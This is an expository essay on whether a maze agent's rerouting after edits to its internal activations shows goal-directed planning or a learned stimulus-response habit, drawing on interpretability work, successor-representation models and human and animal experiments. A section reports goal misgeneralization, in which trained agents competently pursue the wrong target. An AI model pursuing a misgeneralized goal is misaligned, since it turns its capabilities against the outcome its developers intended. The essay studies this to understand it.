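# Whether rerouting after a world-state edit shows a stable goal or a stimulus-response mapping

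## What a world-state edit is and why its result has two explanations

A world-state edit changes the internal activations of a trained artificial agent so that the agent represents a different state of its surroundings while its real input stays the same. Researchers make such edits to learn how the agent picks its actions. An agent reroutes when, after an edit, it takes a different path that would be right if the edited state were real. Such an agent seems to have a goal and some grasp of its surroundings, but a much simpler system could take the same path.

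*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a neural network that steers a simulated mouse through mazes with a piece of cheese in them. At every step, the network receives a picture of the whole maze and returns a probability for each possible move. Partway through the network, Mini and colleagues found groups of numbers that are high at the position of the cheese and low elsewhere. They raised one of these numbers at a position where there was no cheese, without changing the picture, and the mouse often walked to that position. They took this as evidence that the network contains representations of its goals, and that an experimenter can redirect them to a new target.

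### Policies, activations, features and probes

The maze network is a policy. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines a policy as a mapping from the agent's history (everything it has observed and done so far) and its task to a probability distribution over actions, written $\pi(a \mid h, g)$. When the agent can see the full state of a known environment, the current state can replace the history. The definition specifies only the inputs and outputs, so a lookup table and a program that simulates many possible futures before each move are both policies.

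The network turns the picture into a move through layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of earlier layers. These intermediate numbers are called activations, and the maze network recomputes them at every step. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusted, and they stay fixed afterwards. A world-state edit doesn't change the weights, so whatever the agent learned is still in place.

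A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept, such as "cheese at this square". In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require that a feature both predict the concept and causally affect what the network does about it. Many known features are directions, meaning fixed weighted combinations of many activations.

Researchers check the predictive half with a probe, a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from the activations. For the maze agent, a researcher records activations in many mazes, labels each recording with the true position of the cheese, and fits the classifier to the labels. If the probe then gets the position right in mazes left out of the fitting, the activations carry that information, but the agent may not use it. Barez and colleagues point out that a network can hold information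 left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and that a probe can succeed by picking up something that only correlates with the property of interest. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers likewise distinguishes information, which is activity that correlates with the state of the world, from use, which is activity that plays a role further down in the system. Probes detect only information, so researchers need an intervention, such as a world-state edit, to show use.

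In general, the experimenter finds where the network represents a fact, changes the representation, and lets the agent act. The experimenter can make the change by hand, as with the raised number in the maze network, or by activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the network into another. For example, the experimenter can run the network on a maze with the cheese somewhere else and copy the relevant activations into the run under study. Since the maze network recomputes everything from the picture at each step, the experimenter has to repeat the change each time. Otherwise the real picture would restore the old value.

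If the agent's behaviour shifts to fit the new value, later layers use that feature. If it doesn't shift, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may keep a second copy of the fact somewhere the experimenter has not looked.

### Two explanations of one walk

Suppose the edit works and the mouse walks to the new square. One explanation is that the agent is a planner, a system that picks actions by working out where sequences of actions lead and comparing the results with a goal, which here is reaching the cheese. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes planning as using a world model and a goal to determine a policy. On this explanation, the edit changes only the represented location of the cheese. The agent's goal and its model of what each move does stay the same, and the same computation returns a different route because it starts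 from the altered location.

On the other explanation, training left a mapping from "cheese represented up and to the right" to "go up or right". This is a reactive policy, a learned mapping from current features to actions that does not compute consequences, also called a stimulus-response mapping. It need not be crude. The mapping can take in the walls next to the mouse as well as the direction of the cheese, so that the mouse turns where a corridor turns. And because the network chooses again at every step, a long chain of separate reactions can trace a winding path that looks, from above, like the execution of a plan. (There are designs in between, such as the successor representation, a stored table of which states usually follow which.)

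The edit cannot distinguish the two explanations because it changes an input that they share. Let $c$ be the square where the agent represents the cheese, and let $m$ be everything else it represents about the maze, including its own position. Whether the agent plans or reacts, the later layers compute the next move as some function $F(c, m)$. The experimenter replaces $c$ with $c'$ and observes $F(c', m)$. A sensible new move shows that $F$ depends on the represented location of the cheese and gives a good answer for this pair. Either a search through possible routes or a mapping that training had fitted to good moves in many mazes could produce that result, since training rewards the same moves however the network arrives at them. The two explanations would predict different moves only if training never shaped the mapping for the pair $(c', m)$, and putting the cheese on an ordinary square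 of an ordinary maze will usually not produce such a pair.

After the edit, the picture shows the cheese in one place while the feature puts it in another. This mismatch doesn't necessarily give the layers after the edit an unfamiliar input, because they receive activations, not the picture. If they get the cheese's location only from the edited feature, they receive what they would in a normal maze with the cheese at $c'$. If the true location also reaches them by another path, they receive two conflicting locations, and the mouse may follow the edit only some of the time. That would happen with both a planner and a reactive policy.

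A thermostat shows the same problem in a simpler machine. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) takes this example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. One can describe a thermostat as a reactive device (if the temperature is below the setting, start heating) or as an agent with an aim (keep the temperature close to the setting), and neither description is much simpler than the other. Suppose a world-state edit overwrites a digital thermostat's stored temperature with a value below the setting, in a room that is already warm. The heating comes on, as both descriptions predict, so the result doesn't show which description is better.

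The worry also applies to systems more complex than a thermostat, because skilled, apparently purposeful behaviour is not enough to exclude a reactive policy. Orseau and colleagues' second example is the policy network of AlphaGo, the program built to play the board game go. The network plays at a high level even without the tree search that normally accompanies it. The easiest way to describe its play is that it wants to win, yet Orseau and colleagues class the network on its own as entirely reactive.

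Psychologists have studied a similar problem in animals for decades, as the distinction between goal-directed action and habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes habits as behaviour that runs more automatically, without the goal in memory. *Hierarchical Action Control* defines an action as goal-directed if it is sensitive to changes in its causal relation to its consequences and to changes in the value of those consequences. Many researchers in the field use this definition. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food and then loses its appetite for that food. The lever and the box look exactly as before, so a rat acting purely from habit should keep pressing, while a goal-directed rat should press less. This test changes the value of the outcome while the stimulus stays fixed. A world-state edit instead changes the stimulus,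 or at least its internal representation, and leaves the value of the cheese alone, so a habit tied to that stimulus would also produce a different response.

### Three claims that one result invites

Reports of successful edits tend to shift between three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that the agent represents the current state of its surroundings, such as where the cheese is. A stronger claim is that the agent has a world model, an internal representation of how states follow from earlier states and actions. A third claim is that the agent has a stable goal, an end state or outcome that it brings about even when changed circumstances require a different route.

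Part of the confusion comes from the term "world model." Zhu notes that researchers use it for a wide range of systems, and adopts a broad definition under which a learned representation of the environment's state can qualify even if it leaves out the dynamics. Richens and colleagues define a world model more narrowly, as an approximation, with bounded error, of the transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. They explicitly distinguish this from work that uses the term for representations of the environment's state alone. Under the narrow definition, finding the cheese feature and editing it successfully is evidence that the network uses a state representation, but not yet that it has a world model, because a representation of where things are does not include what happens when the agent moves.

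Good performance alone does not show that an agent has a world model either. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals with a bounded failure rate, its policy determines an approximate transition function. The approximation improves as the agent becomes more reliable or handles longer sequences of goals. They also proved that if an agent is optimal only at goals due immediately after its next action, its policy puts no useful bound on the transition probabilities. The first theorem applies to agents that accept many different goals as input. The maze network takes no such input, so the theorem does not settle its case. Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that the transition function can be approximately recovered from the agent's choices, not that the agent consults a model while choosing.

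A world model does not determine the agent's goal. An agent that heads for the cheese and an agent that heads for the exit could use the same model of corridors and moves. The word "goal" obscures this in maze experiments because it can mean either the square where the target is or the outcome the agent pursues. An edit to the cheese feature changes the target's square. It is evidence about the outcome the agent pursues only if the agent would also seek the cheese when the walls, the starting point, or the presence of a rival object changed.

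Failures are ambiguous too. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that navigates a grid towards a goal square. They warn that consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than the absence of a goal. They also used probes to recover the model's rough internal map of the grid, which let them compare its actions with both that map and the true grid. A move that is wrong on the true grid can be reasonable on a faulty map. By the same reasoning, an agent that fails to reroute after an edit may still have the goal but lack an accurate map or the skill to find the way.

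### Why the difference matters in new circumstances

These claims all predict the same path in familiar mazes, so which one is true matters mainly when circumstances change and their predictions differ. The standard example is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and navigated to the corner.

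Langosco and colleagues consider this failure potentially more dangerous than plain incompetence, because an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. The failure also means that evidence of a good world model doesn't show that the agent has the right goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes this point about agents that plan with separate models of transitions and reward. If the reward model is systematically biased, a better transition model can lead to worse outcomes, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

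Knowing the agent's most recent training task does not settle which explanation is right either. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to seek one object and then, in many cases, a second one. In new mazes with unfamiliar pairs of objects, the agents' choices were mostly consistent with one another, but preferences for the shape or colour of the first object often remained after the second round of training.

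"Pursues the corner" can be read in the same two ways as "pursues the cheese". A mapping that sends the mouse up or right wherever the way is open would also bring it to the upper right corner in many mazes. Langosco and colleagues account for this in their formal definition of goal misgeneralization, which borrows from Orseau and colleagues. A failure counts only if the observed paths are more probable, on average, under a mixture of reward-seeking agents than under a mixture of fixed input-output devices. The two readings lead to different predictions if the usual corridor to the corner is blocked and a longer one that starts downwards is left open. A planner with the corner as its goal and an accurate world model should take the longer corridor, while the simple up-or-right mapping would leave the mouse stuck at the barrier.

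## Writing down the rival explanations and what each predicts

The blocked corridor separates the two explanations because one of them is a definite rule, "go up or right wherever the way is open", and anyone can work out where it leads. Just calling the agent "a reactive policy" doesn't predict a route, because a critic can find some mapping from features to moves that would have produced almost any route the agent takes after an edit. A defender of planning can likewise explain a failure, since a planner with a wrong map can go wrong in many ways. So an experimenter should write down the rival explanations before making the edit, in enough detail to compute the next move each one predicts. The edit is worth making only if some of those predictions differ.

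### Four controllers

Let $s$ be the square where the agent represents itself, $c$ the square where it represents the target, and $w$ the set of ways it represents as closed. A controller is a rule that maps $s$, $c$ and $w$ to a move.

The simplest rival explanation is a reactive policy that stores one move, $a = f(s, c)$, for each combination of the agent's square $s$ and the target's square $c$. It doesn't take the walls as input. It can still turn every corner correctly in a maze that never changes, because the right move from a given square towards a given target is always the same.

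A more capable reactive policy responds to the target and walls together, $a = f(s, c, w)$. It can store "left" for a layout with the left path open and "right" for the same layout with that path closed. Its action for a given combination comes from training on that combination or, in a neural network, from whatever the weights happen to produce for combinations similar to the trained ones.

The planner stores a world model, $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which the represented walls $w$ help to determine, and computes the value of each square from it:

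$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

$R(s)$ is the reward, here 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. A run ends at the target, so the sum is zero there and the target's value is 1. The planner applies the equation to every square repeatedly until the values settle, with each pass carrying value one step further from the target. The planner then moves to the neighbouring square with the highest value.

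The successor representation lies between the reactive policies and the planner. Let $T$ be the matrix of habitual transitions, in which $T(s, s')$ is the probability that the agent goes from $s$ to $s'$ when it behaves as it usually does. The successor representation is the matrix

$$M = I + \gamma T + \gamma^2 T^2 + \dots = (I - \gamma T)^{-1}$$

The entry $M(s, s')$ is the expected number of visits to $s'$ after starting from $s$, with later visits discounted. Multiplying $M$ by the rewards $R$ gives the value of every square at once, $V = MR$. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) explain in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* that an agent can learn $M$ directly, without storing $T$, by adjusting the row for a square each time it leaves that square. Choosing a move then takes a single multiplication instead of repeated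 passes through a model. The drawback is memory use, since $M$ has an entry for every pair of squares.

The successor representation also loses flexibility. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a compiled form of the transition matrix that no longer contains information about individual transitions. The target's position enters only through $R$, so when the target moves, all the values change with it. A wall changes $T$, but every row of $M$ already incorporates the old $T$, so the values stay the same until the agent has relearned the affected rows by walking the new routes.

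### One small maze, two edits

A maze with six squares is enough to make the four controllers act differently. The left path from the start, S, leads to A and then G1. The right path leads to B, where one branch goes straight to G2 and the other goes through C to G1. The agent can move in both directions along every path, and a run ends when it reaches the target. G1 is two steps from S by the left path and three by the right, and G2 is two steps from S by the right path.

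In training, the target was at G1 in some runs and at G2 in others. The agent learned to go left for G1 and right for G2, so from B it always went to G2 and never to C. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a route that reaches the target in $k$ steps has a value of $0.9^k$. The row of $M$ for A contains 1 for A and 0.9 for G1. The row for B contains 1 for B, 0.9 for G2, and 0 for C and G1. The agent scores a first move as 0.9 times the value of the square that move leads to.

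Edit 1 moves the represented target from G1 to G2. Both reactive policies have "right" stored for a target at G2. The successor representation assigns a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to turning right and 0 to turning left. The planner also assigns 0.81 to turning right, but it assigns 0.656 to turning left, because it could still walk back from A through S and reach G2 in four steps total. All four controllers therefore turn right. If a real agent also turns right, the experimenter learns that it uses the edited feature, but not which of the four it resembles.

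Edit 2 leaves the target at G1 and makes the agent represent the way between A and G1 as closed. The planner works outwards from G1 and now gets values of 0.9 for C, 0.81 for B, 0.729 for S and 0.656 for A. Turning right scores 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. Turning left scores 0.590, the value of a five-step route that goes to A, returns to S and continues through B and C, so the planner turns right.

The successor representation still scores left at 0.81 and right at 0 because the wall hasn't changed $M$ or $R$, so it turns left, towards the blocked path. The reactive policy keyed only to the target also turns left, because the target hasn't moved. The reactive policy keyed to target and walls turns right if it was trained on that wall with the target at G1. Otherwise, its training doesn't determine what it does.

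Adding the wall to training doesn't make an agent with a successor representation reroute if it keeps a single table for all layouts. Suppose that in a fraction $q$ of its visits to B the agent went on through C to G1 because the other way was closed. Right then scores $0.729q$, which is at most 0.729. The agent went to A only when the way from A was open, so left still scores 0.81. Only a separate table for each layout would help, but the successor representation would then depend on having met the wall before, like the reactive policy that reads walls.

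### When the agent recomputes the table

Another possibility is an agent that stores the habitual transitions and recomputes $M$ from them before each choice. In grid-maze simulations by Russek and colleagues, this agent adapted immediately to a newly blocked passage, while the ordinary successor representation failed to. It still isn't a planner in the sense used here, because it recomputes where its habits would lead under the new conditions without evaluating whether a different habit would be better.

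In the six-square maze, that agent fails Edit 2. With the way from A closed, turning left no longer leads to G1, so its score drops from 0.81 to 0. Turning right also scores 0, because the agent habitually goes from B to G2. With the scores tied, the agent must guess. If it had gone from B to C on even one visit in ten during training, right would score 0.073 and left somewhat less, and it would turn right every time. A little random exploration in training can therefore let this rival pass Edit 2, so anyone who uses such an edit should know how often the agent took the alternative route before the edit.

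The tie also shows why one correct turn is weak evidence. At a fork with two branches, a controller with no preference turns correctly half the time, and a real planner may do only somewhat better if its choices are noisy. Suppose the planner picks each move with a probability proportional to $e^{5Q}$, a common model of imperfect choice, where $Q$ is the move's score. With scores of 0.729 and 0.590, it turns right in two runs out of three. An experimenter would need roughly seventy independent runs to have a good chance of distinguishing that rate from 50%. Under the same rule, the ordinary successor representation turns left 98% of the time, so it is much easier to exclude.

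Noise aside, some of these failures don't depend on tuning. Russek and colleagues report that in each of their simulated tasks, poor parameter settings could make a successful algorithm fail, but no settings let an algorithm pass if its structure made it fail. An edit that makes a rival fail because of its structure is more useful than one that only makes it do worse, because nobody can explain away the failure by proposing a different learning rate.

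### The same contrast in people

Experimenters have run both kinds of change on human subjects. Many psychologists treated sensitivity to outcome devaluation (as with the rat that loses its appetite for the food) as a sign of planning. Carvalho and colleagues point out that a successor representation is also sensitive to devaluation. In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues published an experiment designed to distinguish planning from a successor representation.

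Participants first watched two sequences of pictures. One ran from state 1 through state 3 to state 5 and paid $10, and the other ran from state 2 through state 4 to state 6 and paid $1. They learned to prefer starting at state 1. They then saw only the later part of each sequence, with one of two changes. Under reward revaluation, the payments swapped, so state 5 paid $1 and state 6 paid $10. Under transition revaluation, the payments stayed the same, but state 3 now led to state 6 and state 4 to state 5. Finally, participants said which start they preferred. State 2 was now the better start in both cases, though nobody had seen a sequence begin there since the change.

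A learner that stores only a value for each starting state keeps preferring state 1 whether the payments or the route changed. A planner combines what it has just learned with what it learned earlier, and switches in both conditions. A learner that uses the successor representation switches only after reward revaluation, when the payments change. Its table still records that state 1 leads to state 5, so it predicts the wrong destination if the route has changed.

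The 58 people in the analysis each played twenty such games, including four controls in which nothing changed. Their preferences shifted more after reward revaluation than after transition revaluation, and both shifts were clearly larger than in the control games. They also answered more slowly after transition revaluation. A pure planner should handle both changes equally well, and a pure successor representation should miss the changed route entirely, so neither fits this pattern. Momennejad and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two.

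Edit 1 resembles reward revaluation and Edit 2 resembles transition revaluation, but the analogy does not hold for reactive policies. A habit does not adapt when the rewards are swapped, whereas moving the represented target changes the cue that the habit responds to. Edit 1 is therefore easier for a reactive policy to pass than reward revaluation, even though both are mathematically changes of reward.

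### Partial success and the policy-revaluation test

The gap between the two conditions could also arise if people plan in both but learn about new rewards faster than about new transitions. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, a later study that ran revaluation tests on 130 low-risk drinkers, includes simulations of such a planner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions.

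Momennejad and colleagues' second experiment addressed this with a condition called policy revaluation, in which only a reward changes, but this changes the best choice at an intermediate point. Participants moved through the rooms of a castle. The first room led to two middle rooms, each of which led to rooms with rewards. During training, the largest reward lay behind one of the middle rooms. Participants then started from the middle rooms and found a large new reward behind the other one, in a room they had had little reason to enter. A planner that learns quickly about rewards should now change its choice in the first room, but one that uses a successor representation should not, because its table reflects the old habit in the middle room and so doesn't connect the first room with the new reward.

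More people changed their first choice after ordinary reward revaluation than after policy revaluation. Policy revaluation and transition revaluation did not differ significantly (p = 0.58), and all three produced more switching than the control condition. Slow learning about transitions can't easily explain why fewer people switched after policy revaluation than after reward revaluation, because policy revaluation changed no transitions.

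The six-square maze has an equivalent, Edit 3, which moves the represented target from G1 to C. Like Edit 1, it closes no path. But the agent never went from B to C in training, and the successor representation scores both first moves at 0. The planner scores right at 0.81 and left, the three-step route through G1, at 0.729. So changing only the target's position can make a successor representation fail if the new position is off the agent's habitual paths. Recomputing the table from the stored transitions doesn't help, because the agent's habit at B is still out of date.

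People's partial success on transition revaluation is harder to interpret. The mixture model attributes it to planning, but *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (Geerts, Stachenfeld and Burgess, 2019) describes a simulated agent that shows partial transition revaluation without planning or replaying old experience. The agent uses a successor representation that also tracks how uncertain its entries are and which entries tend to vary together. During the first phase, the predictions for state 1 and state 3 vary together because one state always leads to the other. When the agent later sees state 3 lead to state 6, it adjusts the row for state 1 as well.

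An agent can also adapt through replay. Russek and colleagues had an agent update its table between trials by replaying stored transitions, each time substituting the best available next action for the one it had actually taken. After 10,000 replayed samples, the agent solved policy revaluation as well as a planner did. With too few samples, it performed like the ordinary successor representation, which handles only changed rewards.

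Both mechanisms need a learning phase, either in the changed part of the maze or in the pause after it. A world-state edit does not require one. If the experimenter freezes the weights, makes the edit and records the next move, a network without memory cannot revise a stored table. This is an advantage over the human experiments, in which participants had to learn about the change before being tested on it. An agent whose memory persists between steps could still revise something, so the experimenter should record the first move separately from later ones.

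### A habit that passes for planning

Each revaluation game yields only one informative choice, at the end, so researchers who wanted hundreds from each subject turned to the two-step task. The history of that task shows the risk of treating a behavioural signature as proof of planning.

In each trial the subject picks action A or action B (unrelated to the squares above). Action A usually leads to state *a* and action B to state *b*, but in 30% of trials the action leads to the other state, which is called a rare transition. In whichever state it reaches, the subject makes a second choice and either receives a reward or doesn't. The chances of reward drift slowly over the session, so the subject has to keep adjusting.

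Suppose the subject picks A, lands in *b* through a rare transition, and gets a reward. A learner that only strengthens rewarded actions becomes more likely to pick A again. A planner becomes more likely to switch to B, because *b* now looks good and B is the usual way to get there. Researchers therefore measure how often subjects repeat their first choice. They infer learning without a model if only reward affects that rate, and planning if the effect of reward reverses after a rare transition.

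Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated several agents on this task and found that the inference can fail. They first noticed that planning has little benefit in the original version. With the best settings, the planner earned a reward in 55.7% of trials and the simple learner in 55.8%, against 50% for random choice throughout. Animals are unlikely to make the effort to plan for so little gain. A reduced version has one action in each second state, common transitions in 80% of trials, and reward chances of 80% and 20% that swap every fifty trials. In that version, the planner earned a reward in 64.9% of trials and the simple learner in 59.4%.

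The stronger contrast created a statistical problem. In the reduced version, even the simple learner showed the planner's signature, although its update ignored transitions. An agent that already strongly prefers the better action tends to choose it, and that choice makes rewarded common transitions and unrewarded rare ones more frequent. Those outcomes therefore correlate with repeated choices because of the agent's preference before the trial. Adding a term to the analysis for the tendency to repeat correct choices removed the false signature.

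Akam and colleagues found another problem, which no such correction removes. Across many swaps of the reward chances, the location of the last reward predicts which action will be rewarded next. An agent can learn four fixed responses: after a reward in *a*, pick A; after a reward in *b*, pick B; after no reward in *a*, pick B; after no reward in *b*, pick A. These are stimulus-response habits with the last outcome as the stimulus. They produce a strong version of the planner's signature, and when Akam and colleagues tuned every agent for reward, the agent with these habits collected more reward than the simple learner.

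An analysis that looks back over several trials can distinguish the four-response agent from a planner, because only the most recent trial affects the agent's choices, while a planner's reflect many earlier ones. The same analysis does not distinguish a planner from a more refined habit, which keeps a running estimate of which second state is currently the good one, updates it by Bayes' rule after every trial, and maps it to an action (if *a* is good, pick A). This agent never represents what an action leads to, yet its behaviour over many trials looked very similar to the planner's, and its earnings in the reduced task were not significantly different.

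Akam and colleagues could still distinguish the two by fitting both models to the data and comparing the likelihoods. But they had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each, and the true model was always among the candidates. Real data sets are smaller, and real subjects may mix strategies. Akam and colleagues don't think the problem undermines most of the human work, since people typically did about 200 trials and knew the structure of the task from the instructions. They are concerned about animals that train for weeks and have time to learn the regularity.

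Artificial agents are much closer to the animals in this respect, because they often train for millions of steps. The refined habit also closely resembles the reactive policy based on target and walls. Each takes an accurate summary of the situation as input and produces the response that has worked in that situation before. Evidence that an agent has a good internal map therefore doesn't count against the reactive explanation, because the strongest version of that explanation assumes the same map.

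### Reversing the transitions

Akam and colleagues suggested fixing this by occasionally reversing the transitions, so that action A sometimes becomes the usual way to *b*. A reward in *a* then no longer predicts which action will be rewarded next. A planner that keeps updating its estimate of the transitions needs no new kind of computation, but a habit of picking A whenever *a* is good goes wrong after every reversal.

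Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues (2021), in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, built this version for mice. A mouse poked its nose into a top or bottom port, which usually lit up a particular side port, where it might get water. Both the chances of water and the links between central and side ports changed in blocks. Over 230,237 trials, 17 mice tracked the better choice, picking it 68% of the time by the end of blocks in which one choice was better. They adapted somewhat faster when the links reversed than when the chances of water did. In a direct comparison, mice behaved very differently in the version with fixed links, which suggests that they used different strategies there.

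In the repaired task, mice were more likely to repeat a choice after a common transition, as a planner still learning the links should be. A simulated learner without a model showed hardly any such effect. But the model that best fit the mice's behavior combined planning with simple reinforcement, forgetting and a tendency to repeat earlier choices, so the task didn't show that the mice were pure planners. *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* adds a doubt about the standard task, because choices there don't distinguish a subject who plans before choosing from one who uses a model after each outcome to correct stored values. That kind of correction can't occur between a world-state edit and the next move if there is no outcome in between.

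Reversals also make the habit harder to learn, but not impossible. The mouse task has three settings of the reward chances and two settings of the links, so there are six kinds of block. An agent that could infer which kind it was in would need only six stored responses. When Akam, Costa and Dayan proposed the change, they acknowledged that a fixed mapping can still solve the task, but that it must depend on a more complicated combination of past rewards and transitions.

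A designer of edits can control the number of situations. The six-square maze has six passages, each open or closed, which gives 64 layouts for each target, and training could easily cover them all. A ten-by-ten grid has 180 places for a wall between neighbouring squares, which allows $2^{180}$ layouts. No training run covers more than a tiny fraction of them, and a reactive policy can succeed on the rest only as far as its responses generalize from the layouts in its training.

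The table gives each controller's first move in the six-square maze, with the scores for right and left where the controller computes them. It assumes the training described above, with every way open and B always leading to G2.

| Controller | Edit 1: target moves from G1 to G2 | Edit 2: target stays at G1, way A–G1 closes | Edit 3: target moves from G1 to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive policy keyed to target | Right | Left (wrong) | Not settled by training |
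| Reactive policy keyed to target and walls | Right | Not settled by training; right if trained on that wall | Not settled by training |
| Successor representation, stored table | Right (0.81 against 0) | Left (0 against 0.81, wrong) | Tie (0 against 0) |
| Successor representation, recomputed from edited transitions | Right (0.81 against 0) | Tie (0 against 0) | Tie (0 against 0) |
| Planner | Right (0.81 against 0.656) | Right (0.729 against 0.590) | Right (0.81 against 0.729) |

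## Moving the target inside the agent's map

In the six-square maze, moving the represented target (Edit 1) made all four controllers turn the same way. In the best-documented edit of this kind on a trained network, Mini and colleagues (2023) moved the represented location of the cheese in their maze-solving mouse. They measured the effect across whole mazes, and the places where the mouse ignored the edit are more informative than those where it followed it.

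### From hiding the cheese to moving it

Langosco and colleagues had trained fifteen maze networks, which differed in where the cheese could appear during training. In the one that Mini and colleagues mainly studied, the cheese was always within the top-right 5 by 5 squares. This network has 3.5 million parameters and no memory, and it trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated mazes, with a reward only for reaching the cheese. When the cheese could later appear anywhere, the mouse went to it in some mazes and to the top-right corner in others. In a few, it did neither and settled in a dead end short of the corner.

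Most of the network consists of fifteen convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position of the picture. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a channel, that keeps the picture's spatial arrangement, so cheese at the top left of the maze can raise the numbers at the top left of a channel. Mini and colleagues made their edits about halfway through the network, where there are 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 numbers.

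Their first edit hid the cheese. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, keeping the mouse at its starting square, and called the difference in activations the cheese vector. They then subtracted this vector at every step of a normal run. The effect was clearest at the decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. Over 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese there fell from 0.81 to 0.03.

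Adding the vector had almost no effect on how often the mouse sought cheese, though it should have increased this if the vector measured how strongly the network is drawn to cheese. Grietzer suggested that the vector encodes the presence of cheese at a particular spot. Subtracting it would then hide the cheese, while adding it would give the later layers no new information. If so, a vector from one maze should work in another only when the cheese is in nearly the same place, and the team found that it did transfer when the two positions were within about two squares of each other. In many mazes, subtracting the vector also had the same effect as removing the cheese from the image. In a few it didn't, so hiding the cheese is a good approximation of what the vector does but not a complete account.

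Grietzer then looked through the channels that the cheese vector affected and noticed that channel 55 was positive at the cheese and negative elsewhere. The team inspected all 128 channels and found eleven that visibly follow the cheese around the maze. With these channels, the team could move the represented cheese as well as hide it.

### How often the mouse follows

In the first test, Mini and colleagues replaced the eleven channels' activations with those from a run on another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, copying them from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, even if the walls differ. Across 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was in a different one. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's position.

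The 40% includes any change in the likeliest action, even a change to a wrong one, so it is not a rate of correct rerouting. A perfect edit would also score below 100%, because two cheese positions often require the same turn at a given fork.

Another measurement on 30 mazes gave a smaller contrast. Averaged over every open square, the action probabilities shifted by 1.26% when the patched channels came from a maze with randomly placed cheese and by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place. For eleven other channels picked at random, the shifts were 0.54% and 0.60%. Mini and colleagues thought this result somewhat weak for channels supposed to track only cheese. They also noted that the average can't distinguish many tiny shifts from a few large ones at important forks.

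The better-known edit raises a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5. The team tuned this value on one maze, and it is higher than the values real cheese produces. They also tried setting one activation to +1.0 in each of the eleven channels.

To compare the two edits, they calculated how likely the mouse was to walk directly from its start to each square of the maze when the edit targeted that square. Long paths contain more chances to deviate, so they took the geometric mean of the probabilities along the path:

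$$P_{\text{path}} = \Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of the correct move at step $i$. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 for the edit to all eleven channels.

It is easy to mistake these figures for success rates. If every step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk the whole path without a deviation only 1.3% of the time. At 0.695, it would do so 2.6% of the time. (It could still arrive more often than that, since a mouse that steps back can correct itself.)

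Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues inferred that the network has other, undiscovered cheese-seeking mechanisms. They had removed the cheese from the picture for the edits, so no real cheese competed with the false one. But those mechanisms would still have responded to a maze without cheese, which may have weakened the edits' effect.

### Where the steering fades

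The path probability depends strongly on how far the target is from the mouse's usual route, which the averages don't show. The mouse always starts at the bottom left, and its usual route leads to the top right. The probability is about 0.9 for targets on that route. It falls below 0.3 for targets 25 steps off the route and levels off near 0.2, the value for a mouse choosing at random among its five actions. When the team copied channels from mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse still usually went to the top right.

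Some of the success near the route isn't due to the edit, because the mouse was likely to go there anyway. Mini and colleagues therefore divided the probability of reaching each location with the edit by the probability without it. The ratio stayed above 1 at every distance, so the edit helps even far from the route, but often not enough to get the mouse there.

A planner with an accurate map and the cheese as its only goal should have no special difficulty with the bottom-right corner. A reactive policy might well have some, because training never put cheese outside the top-right region and its response would plausibly weaken as the situation looks less like training. A successor representation would also fit the pattern. In Edit 3 it assigned no value to a target off the agent's habitual paths, and this mouse's habitual paths lead to the top right. The network can't have stored a table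 for a maze it has never seen, but it could have learned to estimate from the picture where its usual behavior would take it.

The behavioural statistics, which involve no edits, show a similar dependence on the training region. Mini and colleagues recorded 5,239 runs in mazes that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 squares. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs, so always predicting success would be right that often. A regression on three distances was right 82.4% of the time, which removes a little more than a third of the errors. The distances were the straight line from the cheese to the top-right square, and both the number of steps and the straight line from the decision square to the cheese. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese as each distance grew.

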